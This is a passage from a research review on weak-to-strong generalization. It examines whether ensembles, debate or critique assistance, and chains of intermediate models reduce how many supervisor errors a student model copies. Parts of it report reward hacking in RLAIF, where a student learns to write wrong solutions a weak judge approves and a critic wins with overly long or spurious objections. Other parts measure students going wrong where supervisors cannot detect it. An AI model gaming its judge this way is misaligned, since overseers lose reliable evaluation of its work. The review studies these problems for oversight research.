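| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | 58.6% → 58.1% | 58.9% ± 0.7 → 61.7% ± 0.6 |
| Pythia 1B and 2.8B | 58.6% → 59.0% | 61.5% ± 1.4 → 64.0% ± 0.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B | 66.9% → 67.3% | 67.9% ± 0.8 → 68.9% ± 1.1 |

In the first two rows, the students gained about 3 points from labels that were, if anything, slightly worse. We would expect this if ensembling made the supervisor's errors harder to learn without making them rarer. It is probably the best published hint that an ensemble can reduce copying without making the labels more accurate.

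There are at least two other explanations. The first is that choosing the right option is only one measure of label quality. The ensembles predicted individual answer tokens better than single experts did in all 15 pairs, and a student may have learned from the better wording even where the ensemble chose the right option no more often than the expert did.

The second is selection. Agrawal and colleagues chose the number of boosting rounds with a validation set, apparently based on how each student turned out, since the same 70M supervisor has three rounds for one student, four for another and five for a third. Picking the best of several ensembles and comparing it with a single fixed baseline favours the ensemble even when its labels are no better. Many of the smaller supervisors were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing on two-option questions. It is hard to see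 what students could learn from an ensemble of them, yet these students also improved, mostly by a point or two, which looks more like the result of selection than of learning.

### Choosing a supervisor for each question

Other methods keep the supervisors separate. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) argued that voting works badly when only one or two supervisors are right, since the rest outvote them. They used image classifiers that specialise in different kinds of image, and used the student to select which specialist's labels to accept.

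The student first trains on a generalist's labels. For each image, the method then picks the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's own, and drops labels that conflict too much with the student's predictions. The student trains on the remaining labels, and the process repeats with narrower specialists. The generalist was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the student was a much stronger vision model with a ceiling of 74%.

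Liu and Alahi report that this beat training with a single generalist by more than 15% on the image task from the original weak-to-strong experiments. But the single generalist was a weaker supervisor than the specialists together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several supervisors. It also measures performance and doesn't trace copied mistakes.

Letting the student choose between specialists could reduce or increase copying. The student can reject a specialist's mistake if its own prediction is already correct. But it learned from the generalist first, so its choices may reflect the generalist's mistakes. Suppose the student has learned from the generalist to label wolves as huskies. If a dog specialist then labels a wolf "husky" and a wildlife specialist labels it "wolf", the method chooses the dog specialist's label, which reinforces the copied mistake.

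Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, showed the student every supervisor's label and compared several ways of learning from them. In the naive version, the student's loss is a weighted sum of its cross-entropy with each label. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so if the weights add up to 1,

w_1 × CE(student, label 1) + w_2 × CE(student, label 2) = CE(student, w_1 × label 1 + w_2 × label 2)

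The naive version is therefore the same as training on the averaged label, and it removes only what averaging removes.

In the Bayesian version, the student gives each answer k a positive score a_k. Its probability for that answer is a_k ÷ a_0, where a_0 is the sum of the scores, and a larger sum means more confidence. For a supervisor that chooses answer k, the main part of the loss is

log a_0 − log a_k = −log(a_k ÷ a_0)

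The loss is again ordinary cross-entropy, plus a penalty on evidence for answers that contradict the label. If two supervisors disagree, the penalty reduces the evidence for both answers, so the student should end up less sure. If all the supervisors make the same mistake, the penalty falls mostly on evidence for the correct answer. The method can therefore make a student more cautious about individual supervisors' errors, but it doesn't protect against shared ones.

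Cui and colleagues used 5,000 SciQ questions to train the supervisors, another 5,000 to train the student and 1,000 to test it. They describe the benefit as better supervision and recovered performance, not as fewer copied mistakes. Comparing their method with the naive ensemble, one of the baselines, can show whether the Bayesian loss helps, but not whether several supervisors are better than one equally accurate supervisor. Their method also includes a version of the confidence loss that reduced copying without an ensemble in the original experiments.

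For tasks where the student writes text, the supervisors ranked the student's outputs, and the method allowed for a small, constant chance that any ranking was wrong. This treats the supervisors' mistakes as uniform noise, which students tend to average away anyway.

None of these methods sets its weights according to which errors the student will inherit. Li and Cai note that such methods usually set the weights by hand or by a rule of thumb.

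### How often models make the same mistakes

The ensembles in these experiments removed few mistakes. Bagging reduced the mistakes of Sang and colleagues' GPT2-small supervisor by about 8%, from 33.9% of items to 31.1%. In the Qwen results above, ensembling reduced mistakes by 21% for Quartz with the random split and by 5% to 7% in the other four rows. These figures are net of any new mistakes, since an ensemble can get an item wrong that a single member got right.

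If 17 voters each got 66.1% of items right independently, their majority would be right about 92% of the time. The bagged GPT2-smalls were right 68.9% of the time. The calculation is crude, because some items are harder than others for every model, but it suggests that the models shared most of their mistakes.

Larger and more varied models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli gave the same questions from four datasets to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three datasets test reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence contradicts another, and the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot replies is better. Kohli then simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the models had made mistakes independently.

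| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Panel if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When the simulation sorted questions into three levels of difficulty, difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI. With ten levels, it explained between 13% and 34% across the datasets. Adding more judges didn't help much. On MNLI, the first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's independent information. With judges this correlated, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

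Mixing judges from different developers made little difference. Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike. More complex ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one method, which recovered more on one dataset but did worse than plain voting on another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate shared errors.

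All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such question. About half of these shared mistakes came from calling two sentences contradictory when they weren't, although "contradiction" is the correct answer for only about a sixth of the questions. A bias towards one answer is a simple pattern that a student can learn early, and voting doesn't remove a bias that the judges share.

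On most of the panel's other mistakes, at least one judge was right. The share of votes for each answer includes these correct minority votes, which are lost if a student is trained only on the majority's choice. But Kohli trained no student, so it remains a guess that training on vote shares would lead a student to copy fewer mistakes.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is small. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that uses language models to check labels for online shopping data, applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations and found them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge. Family did matter here, with an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

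People may share fewer mistakes with each other than models do. Kohli estimates that a panel of human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three text datasets, about twice as many as the models. However, the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it ignores individual habits. If it is roughly right, experiments with ensembles of models understate how many errors a human committee could remove.

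### Similarity between supervisor and student

An ensemble's members can differ from one another and still share mistakes with the student. Goel and colleagues studied that second kind of similarity with their chance-corrected agreement score:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer when each picks one according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of two-answer questions. If they were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, the score is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

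Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between supervisor and student for 12 pairs on 15 tasks, before the student was trained. The less similar the two were, the more the student improved (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation comes from the difference in accuracy between them. After controlling for that difference, the correlation shrinks to −0.35, and similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. The finding is correlational, and every supervisor was a single model rather than an ensemble.

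It isn't clear what this implies for ensembles. Bagging removes the quirks of individual members, which may make the supervisor more similar to other models, including the student. Adding an unusual model could have the opposite effect. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. An ensemble of better models may therefore have fewer errors that are unique to one member and that voting can remove.

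Similarity also matters when supervisors score a student's answers instead of supplying their own. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like theirs, after controlling for accuracy. A panel of similar judges might therefore reward a student for making the mistakes the judges share.

The same study comes nearest to measuring copied errors item by item. When the supervisor was wrong and the truth-trained student was right, the weak-to-strong student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated about 28% of these supervisor-specific errors. Some of those errors would have occurred anyway, because training runs vary. But the students were trained with the confidence loss, and they would probably have copied more errors without it.

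The average accuracies allow a rough estimate of how many errors were copied. The supervisors were wrong on about 21% of test items, and the truth-trained students would have got about half of these right. The supervisors' students repeated the errors on 28% of that half, or around 3% of all items. They also learned some things from their supervisors that the truth-trained students had not learned from correct labels. They were right on 42.2% of the items where only the supervisor had been right, or about 1% of all items.

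### What the accuracies leave open

Neither Sang and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues report a figure like that 28% for an ensemble, and it can't be calculated from accuracies. The 17 bagged GPT2-smalls were wrong on 31.1% of items and their GPT2-XL student on 31.8%, so the student could have repeated anywhere from none to all of the ensemble's mistakes. With the single GPT2-small, which was wrong on 33.9%, the repeat rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 94%. Bagging might therefore have raised the repeat rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

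Students of ensembles probably copy fewer errors when the ensemble makes fewer, as the boosted Qwen supervisors did. There is no good evidence yet on whether they copy a smaller share of the errors that remain. The Pythia results hint that they might, while the results with 17 GPT2-smalls suggest that bagging alone doesn't make small models' errors less harmful. Anyone who kept the answers from these experiments could count the copied errors without new training runs, because the experiments produced supervisor and student answers for every test item. Agrawal and colleagues' experiments also produced answers from a student trained on the true labels.

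## Does AI assistance to the supervisor change what the student copies?

An AI assistant may have knowledge that all the supervisors lack, so it can sometimes remove a mistake that every supervisor makes, which voting can't do. But the assistant makes mistakes too, and a supervisor who trusts it will pass some of them on to the student. Only a few experiments have trained a student with an assisted supervisor, and none of those described below counted copied mistakes item by item.

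### Critique, debate and consultation

In a critique, the assistant looks for flaws in an answer before the supervisor judges it. A hurried supervisor might approve a program that works on ordinary inputs but crashes on an empty list, and an assistant that points out the crash prevents that error. But the assistant could also report a bug that doesn't exist and cause the supervisor to reject a working program. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems.

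In a debate, two models, often copies of the same one, argue for opposite answers and the supervisor decides between them. This should help if a false claim is easier to refute than to defend. Debate removes an error when one side exposes it, but adds one when the wrong side is more convincing or when neither model has learned the fact that would settle the question.

In a consultation, a single assistant supplies information or argues for one answer. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) describes a version in which the supervisor can also ask the assistant questions. Consultation can fill a gap in the supervisor's knowledge, but there is no opponent to challenge a false statement.

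Other forms of help give the supervisor more control. For example, in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li et al., 2025), a strong model wrote a small decision tree for each item. The weak model then picked the informative steps from the tree and made the final annotation.

Whatever the form,

errors after help = errors before − errors corrected + errors introduced

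The supervisor's accuracy shows only the net change in its mistakes. If they fall from 300 to 200, the assistant may have corrected 100 and introduced none, or corrected 180 and introduced 80. In the second case, the assistant introduced 40% of the mistakes left in the labels.

### Background notes from a larger model

In 2024, Sang and colleagues tested consultation and debate on the same SciQ questions they used for their ensembles. The supervisor was Qwen-1.8B-chat, a small chatbot model that they had not trained on the task. The assistant and the student were separate copies of the larger Qwen-7B.

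In the consultation, the assistant wrote background information about each question, and the supervisor then judged whether a proposed answer was correct. In the debate, two copies of the assistant argued for and against the answer.

| Help given to the supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
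| One round of debate | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Three rounds of debate | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background knowledge reduced the supervisor's mistakes by 23% and the student's by 13%. It helped in four of the five subjects tested, most in chemistry. As with the ensembles, these accuracies don't determine the repeat rate, which could have been anything up to 54% without background knowledge and up to 61% with it.

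Debate made the supervisor slightly less accurate. In one published example, the supervisor had to judge whether "hydrogen" was the correct answer to a question about what organic chemistry studies. Without help, it correctly rejected the answer. In the debate, one side defended the answer by claiming that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms, and the other explained that organic chemistry studies compounds containing carbon. After reading both arguments, the supervisor accepted "hydrogen". Sang and colleagues suspected that the text was too long for such a small model to handle and that the debaters were poor at following instructions.

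When the student saw five labelled examples in its prompt instead of being finetuned, the assisted labels raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points, or 0.7 points when the prompt included the supervisor's confidence. A student has little chance to learn its supervisor's labelling patterns from five examples, so it probably relied mostly on its own knowledge whether or not the supervisor had assistance.

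### Separating debate from ensembling

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained their supervisor to use debates. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued over each question for three turns. The supervisor, the smaller Qwen-7B, was then trained on the questions with correct labels and the debate transcripts attached. It could therefore learn which arguments tend to go with right answers, a chance Sang and colleagues' supervisor never had.

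The full method trained four such supervisors, each on different debates about the same questions, and averaged their predictions. A Qwen-14B student then trained on the averages. The four datasets covered science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), everyday reasoning about stories (CosmosQA) and preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH).

| Student trained by | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
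|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor without debates | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| One supervisor with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Four supervisors with the same debates | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Four supervisors with different debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

Giving one supervisor debates to read improved its student by at most 0.2 points. Adding three more supervisors that read the same debates improved the student by at most another 0.2 points. Most of the improvement came from giving each supervisor different debates, which added 0.4 to 0.8 points.

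This last gain may have come about because four debates contain more useful information than one, or because reading different debates makes the supervisors' mistakes more varied, so that averaging cancels more of them. Lang and colleagues didn't test four supervisors without debates, so their results don't show how much an ordinary ensemble would have gained.

The differences are also small, and the paper gives no error bars. On a test of 2,000 items, an accuracy near 92% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gain of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. The AnthropicHH results provide very little evidence, because even the truth-trained student did about as well as random guessing.

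The PGR figures look more impressive, rising from 44% to 77% on SciQ and from 30% to 57% on CosmosQA. But Lang and colleagues always used the accuracy of the supervisor without debates as the baseline for PGR, and they don't report how accurate the supervisors became with debates. If the four supervisors together had reached 92.6% on SciQ, a student that imitated them perfectly would also have scored 92.6%, with the same PGR of 77%. These results don't show whether the student filtered out its supervisors' errors or copied better supervisors.

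Debate did better than the two alternatives Lang and colleagues tried. One was a consultant that argued for a randomly chosen answer, which they admit is a weak comparison because half of its arguments were for the wrong side. The other, market-making, used one debater that always argued against the answer the unaided supervisor preferred. Debates longer than three turns didn't help, and accuracy fell consistently as the transcripts grew.

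### When a critic improves the labels

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when assistance improves the labels themselves, using 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model, the proposer, offered a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, chose whether to agree. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution to the judge and there was no critic.

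They scored the judge by macro-F1. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the judge identifies one class of solutions, penalizing both the ones it misses and the ones it wrongly includes. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for correct solutions and the F1 for incorrect ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 60% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it never identifies an incorrect solution.

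Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three of the five pairings, and the other two showed no significant effect. In one of those three, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14 points to 7. An accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), adds three pairings on mathematics problems and gives the judge's score when it saw only the solution.

| Task | Strong model and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
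|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
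| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The "solution only" column is the more useful baseline for a developer deciding whether to assist a supervisor, and debate looks less useful for mathematics when compared with it. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy only because consultancy had made the judge worse. With Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, labels were worse after a debate than with no help.

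One commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 could favour debate just because debate makes the judge's verdicts more evenly balanced. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracies, which showed debate still beating consultancy by 8 to 11 points in the three original pairings where it had helped.

In those three pairings, debate lowered the rate of false approvals, where the judge accepts an incorrect solution, by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the rate of false rejections stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider false approvals worse for training because the student learns that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer.

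Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict on 94–99% of items with or without them. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant still produced worse results than debate. So in practice, these experiments mostly tested the effect of an independent critique.

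### Checking the critic or taking its word

In all three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when shown only the solution. In all three, the judge also checked the critic's claims, for instance by working through an input that would break the program according to the critique.

In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's claims without testing them. Elasky and colleagues sampled the judges' correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done its own checking. With a critic, the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61–67% to 25–53% for Qwen3-4B. The judges in the successful pairings did their own checking in at least 78% of cases, with or without a critic.

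Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis that the five pairings support.

The critic's mistakes still reach the labels when the judge checks its work. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports that, on the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (roughly, how often it recognised the right verdict) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But the post concludes that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", although it was told to verify the solution itself.

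When the critics were wrong, they had usually approved an incorrect solution and rarely invented an objection. The remaining label errors therefore probably come from flaws that the critics missed too.

Elasky and colleagues measured only label quality. They didn't train a student on the labels, and they note that better labels don't guarantee a better student.

### Training a student against its own critic

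In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a student with a critic's help. The student, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct, and the student's reward was the share of votes in favour.

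In this kind of training, the student copies the judge's errors without seeing the judge's own answers. It learns to write incorrect solutions that the judge approves, which is called reward hacking. Without a critic, the student's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

In the debate version, the judge also read a critique of each solution. The critic was the same model as the student with a different prompt, and it earned more reward the less the judge approved of the solution. The student's accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, while a student rewarded for truly correct answers reached 77.3%.

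Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, but they measure the gap from the accuracy of the student trained without a critic. If the gap is measured from the judge's own accuracy at solving the problems (66.7%), the student recovered about 56% of it without a critic and 76% with one.

They also tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth during training. The match steadily worsened without a critic but held up much longer with one. This comes closer to measuring copying than accuracy alone does, because it shows whether the student is moving towards answers the judge gets wrong. But it doesn't identify which of the judge's errors the student learned, or how many of the same mistakes a student trained on the truth would make.

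Some of the delay may also have come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate version to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the student to write solutions. So after the same number of steps, the student had had less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain real flaws. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such limits would probably end with the critic exploiting the judge. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the student became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

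### When the assistant and the student are the same model

All three experiments that trained a student used the same model as both assistant and student. Sang and colleagues used Qwen-7B, Lang and colleagues used Qwen-14B, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single network to play both roles. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) likewise uses a weaker model's judgments of debates between expert models to update those experts. Using the same model makes sense because the strongest assistant available may well be the model that needs supervision, but it makes copied errors hard to recognise.

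Suppose the assistant has learned the false claim that bats are blind. It includes this claim in its notes, and the supervisor, who had no firm view, marks "bats can see" as incorrect. The student already makes the same error, so it readily learns the label. The error looks like the student's own, although a correct label might have fixed it.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 two-answer questions, an unassisted supervisor gets 300 wrong, and its student repeats 150 of those mistakes. An assistant then corrects 180 of the supervisor's mistakes but introduces 80 new ones, and a new student trains on the resulting labels.

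| Questions | Number | New student wrong | Truth-trained student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the assistant corrected | 180 | 12 | 12 |
| Original mistakes that remain | 120 | 48 | 24 |
| Mistakes the assistant introduced | 80 | 64 | 40 |

In this example, excess copying falls from 38 points to 24 when researchers count only the mistakes in the new student's training labels. The student repeats 112 of those 200 mistakes, or 56%. Comparing the student with the original supervisor makes the drop look much larger, because the repeat rate falls from 50% to 20% (60 out of 300) and excess copying falls to 8 points. But most of the original supervisor's mistakes are no longer in the labels, so the student had no chance to learn them there.

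The number of mistakes attributed to the labels also depends on the control. Suppose the student got 60 of the 80 introduced questions wrong before any training and 64 wrong after training on the assistant's labels. Subtracting the 60 leaves only 4 mistakes attributed to the labels. Subtracting the truth-trained student's 40 leaves 24, because it also counts mistakes that correct labels would have removed but the assistant's labels did not. Even this control treats the other 40 as the student's own, and anyone who uses the student still gets all 64 wrong answers.

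The argument that assistance makes a supervisor harder to imitate is also weaker when the student starts as a copy of the assistant. Such a student can already produce much of the advice the supervisor will get. To simulate the assisted supervisor, it may only need to learn when the supervisor follows that advice.

The similarity between models' errors suggests that related models could cause a milder version of the same problem. Elasky and colleagues always paired a critic with a judge from the same developer. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* pointed out that such a judge might understand its critic better but might also miss the same errors. The researchers thought shared errors were the more likely effect and planned to test critics from other families. A critic unrelated to the student would still make mistakes, but a student trained on correct labels would be less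 likely to make the same ones, so any mistakes it copied would be easier to detect.

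## Do chains of intermediate models pass on fewer errors?

A bootstrapping chain strengthens the supervisor by putting other models between it and the student. These models train only on labels that originate with the first supervisor, so any other information they have about the task comes from their pretraining. An AI assistant, by contrast, can give a supervisor new information.

1. A small supervisor labels a set of examples, and a slightly larger model trains on them.
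2. The larger model labels a fresh set of examples, and the next model trains on those.
3. This continues until the labels reach the student that the developer wants to use.

The sets need to be fresh because a model that relabels its own training examples may repeat labels it has memorised, including random errors.

The idea of using a chain of models comes from AI alignment. People would align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align a smarter one, and so on. Each supervisor would be only a little weaker than its student.

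### How a mistake survives three steps

Suppose the first supervisor gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each later model repeats 70% of the previous model's mistakes. The first student repeats 280 of the original mistakes, the second 196 and the third 137, or about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343).

That calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally likely to be passed on. Suppose instead that 160 of the 400 mistakes follow a rule so simple that every model learns it, such as calling long answers correct, and that each model repeats half of the other mistakes.

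| | All mistakes equally likely to be repeated | 160 easy to learn, 240 harder |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 400 | 160 + 240 = 400 |
| First student | 280 | 160 + 120 = 280 |
| Second student | 196 | 160 + 60 = 220 |
| Third student | 137 | 160 + 30 = 190 |

The two chains pass on the same share of the original mistakes after one step, but after three steps the first passes on 34% and the second 48%. The second chain's repeat rate rises from 70% to 79% and then 86%, because each step removes mistakes that are harder to copy and leaves the easier ones. However long the second chain gets, the number of original mistakes it passes on never falls below 160.

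A chain also has to pass on fewer mistakes than training the last student directly on the first supervisor's labels. Larger students tend to repeat a smaller share of a supervisor's mistakes, so direct training might pass on fairly few. If the last student would repeat 40% of the mistakes after direct training, the first chain in the table lowers that share and the second raises it.

The intermediate models also make their own mistakes. Suppose that in the first chain each new model adds 40 mistakes on questions that the first supervisor got right, and that later models repeat 70% of those. The last student then makes 225 mistakes, of which 137 came from the first supervisor, 48 came from the intermediate models, and 40 are its own. It repeats 34% of the first supervisor's mistakes but 70% of those made by the model that wrote its labels.

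### The same chain in a linear model

Li and Cai don't study chains, but their linear student is simple enough to analyze in one. It keeps the part of its labels that it can represent and drops the rest. If the last student can represent everything the intermediate model can, and more, it fits the intermediate model's answers exactly and so copies all of that model's errors.

The chain can still differ from direct training in the part of the answer that only the last student can represent. With direct training, the student inherits the first supervisor's error in that part. In a chain, the intermediate model drops the part altogether, so the last student never learns the truth there either. The chain is better only if

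squared size of the supervisor's error in that part > squared size of the truth in that part

The chain lowers the student's squared error by 0.04 if the error is 0.06 and the truth is 0.02, and raises it by 0.04 if those values are reversed.

A pretrained network need not reproduce its labels this faithfully, because it may correct some of them using what it learned in pretraining. A real chain could therefore improve more at each step.

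### Chess, language tasks and reward modelling

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested chains with two intermediate models on chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best first move. The models' pretraining data included chess games between players rated at least 1800 Elo, but those games contained the moves people played rather than the best ones. The first supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. Each later step used another 50,000 puzzles, and the test used 5,000.

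With direct training, PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest supervisors. Accuracy levelled off as student size increased. With the chain, accuracy kept rising with student size, and PGR improved most for the largest students.

Part of this gain may come from avoiding harmful labels. Some students trained directly by much weaker supervisors played worse than the same model without finetuning. A chain that avoids such labels would do better than direct training even if it taught the student little about chess.

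In preliminary experiments, chains of intermediate models brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising because PGR on these tasks stayed about the same or rose as the gap between supervisor and student widened, which removes the reason for splitting the gap into smaller steps. On chess, PGR fell as the gap widened, so several small steps should beat one large one.

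That explanation seems incomplete for reward modelling, because a chain should have some advantage even if PGR is constant. Suppose the first supervisor is 60% accurate, the three larger models have ceilings of 65%, 70% and 75%, and each step recovers 10% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's ceiling. Training the largest model directly on the first supervisor's labels gives 61.5% accuracy. Training through the chain gives the three models accuracies of 60.5%, 61.5% and 62.8%.

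Noise could easily have hidden a gain that small. Or later steps may recover less of the gap than the first. The first supervisor learned from correct labels, whereas the intermediate models learned from flawed ones, and the mistakes that reach them have already proved easy for one model to learn. That would match the rising repeat rate in the table above, but it is a guess, because Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy and PGR of their chains, not which mistakes remained.

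Chess would be a good task for testing whether chains of intermediate models pass on fewer errors, because a position usually has many legal moves, so two models are less likely to choose the same wrong one by chance.

### A lower deception score

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, looked at where a student goes wrong when it has two conflicting goals. A weak model taught a stronger one to prefer harmless replies, while a second set of examples, correctly labelled, taught it to prefer helpful ones. The researchers then found the test items that a student trained only on harmlessness got right and the student with both goals got wrong. The deception score is

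items in this group that the strong model "knows" and the weak model doesn't ÷ all items in this group

A model "knows" an item if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right answer a probability of at least 75%. A high score means the student becomes less harmless mostly where its supervisor is least able to detect it. The measurement doesn't show that the student meant to hide anything, so "deception" is too strong a word for it.

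A GPT-2 or OPT model supervised an intermediate model, which then supervised Mistral-7B. Yang and colleagues tried every model in their line-up between the first supervisor and Mistral-7B as the intermediate, and used the helpfulness examples only in the last step. The deception score was consistently lower with an intermediate model than without one, and accuracy improved. They suggested that the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases that the first supervisor's doesn't, so the student has fewer cases in which it can go wrong unnoticed. They described the effect as limited, and each result comes from a single run.

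Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that a lower deception score does not mean the student copied fewer mistakes. They removed every label on which the weak model was wrong or gave the right answer less than 75% probability, then trained students on the rest. The deception score did not fall, even though these students had no wrong harmlessness labels to copy. The score must therefore largely reflect something else, presumably the influence of the second goal.

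The score is also a percentage, so it can fall even when the number of such mistakes rises. For example, a student with 100 such mistakes in a group of 250 scores 40%, while one with 120 in a group of 400 scores 30%.

Yang and colleagues have a second measure that comes closer to measuring copying. It drops the conflicting goal and starts from the questions that a student trained on correct labels gets right and a weakly supervised student gets wrong. But the chain results use the first measure, and the researchers acknowledge that the second is ambiguous, because a higher value could come from more wrong labels on questions the student knows.

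### Learning a style along with poor answers

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model could learn a style from a weak one without picking up its faults. The weak models were small chatbots that answered questions in the voice of a pirate and often got facts wrong. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, one answered John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

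In the chain, GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on the small model's answers, and GPT-4o-mini trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4o graded the final student from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Somerstep and colleagues compared the chain with their own method, in which the strong model gets a few of the weak answers in its prompt, writes new answers in the same style, and trains on those. The scores below are for 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

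| First supervisor | Chain: content | Chain: style | Rewritten answers: content | Rewritten answers: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.8 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.3 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.1 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

Somerstep and colleagues concluded that the chain somewhat limited the loss of accuracy but still corrupted the strong model too much. The chain's content scores were higher on a second set of questions, from AlpacaEval (3.2 to 7.0), but again lower than the scores for rewritten answers (8.1 to 8.3).

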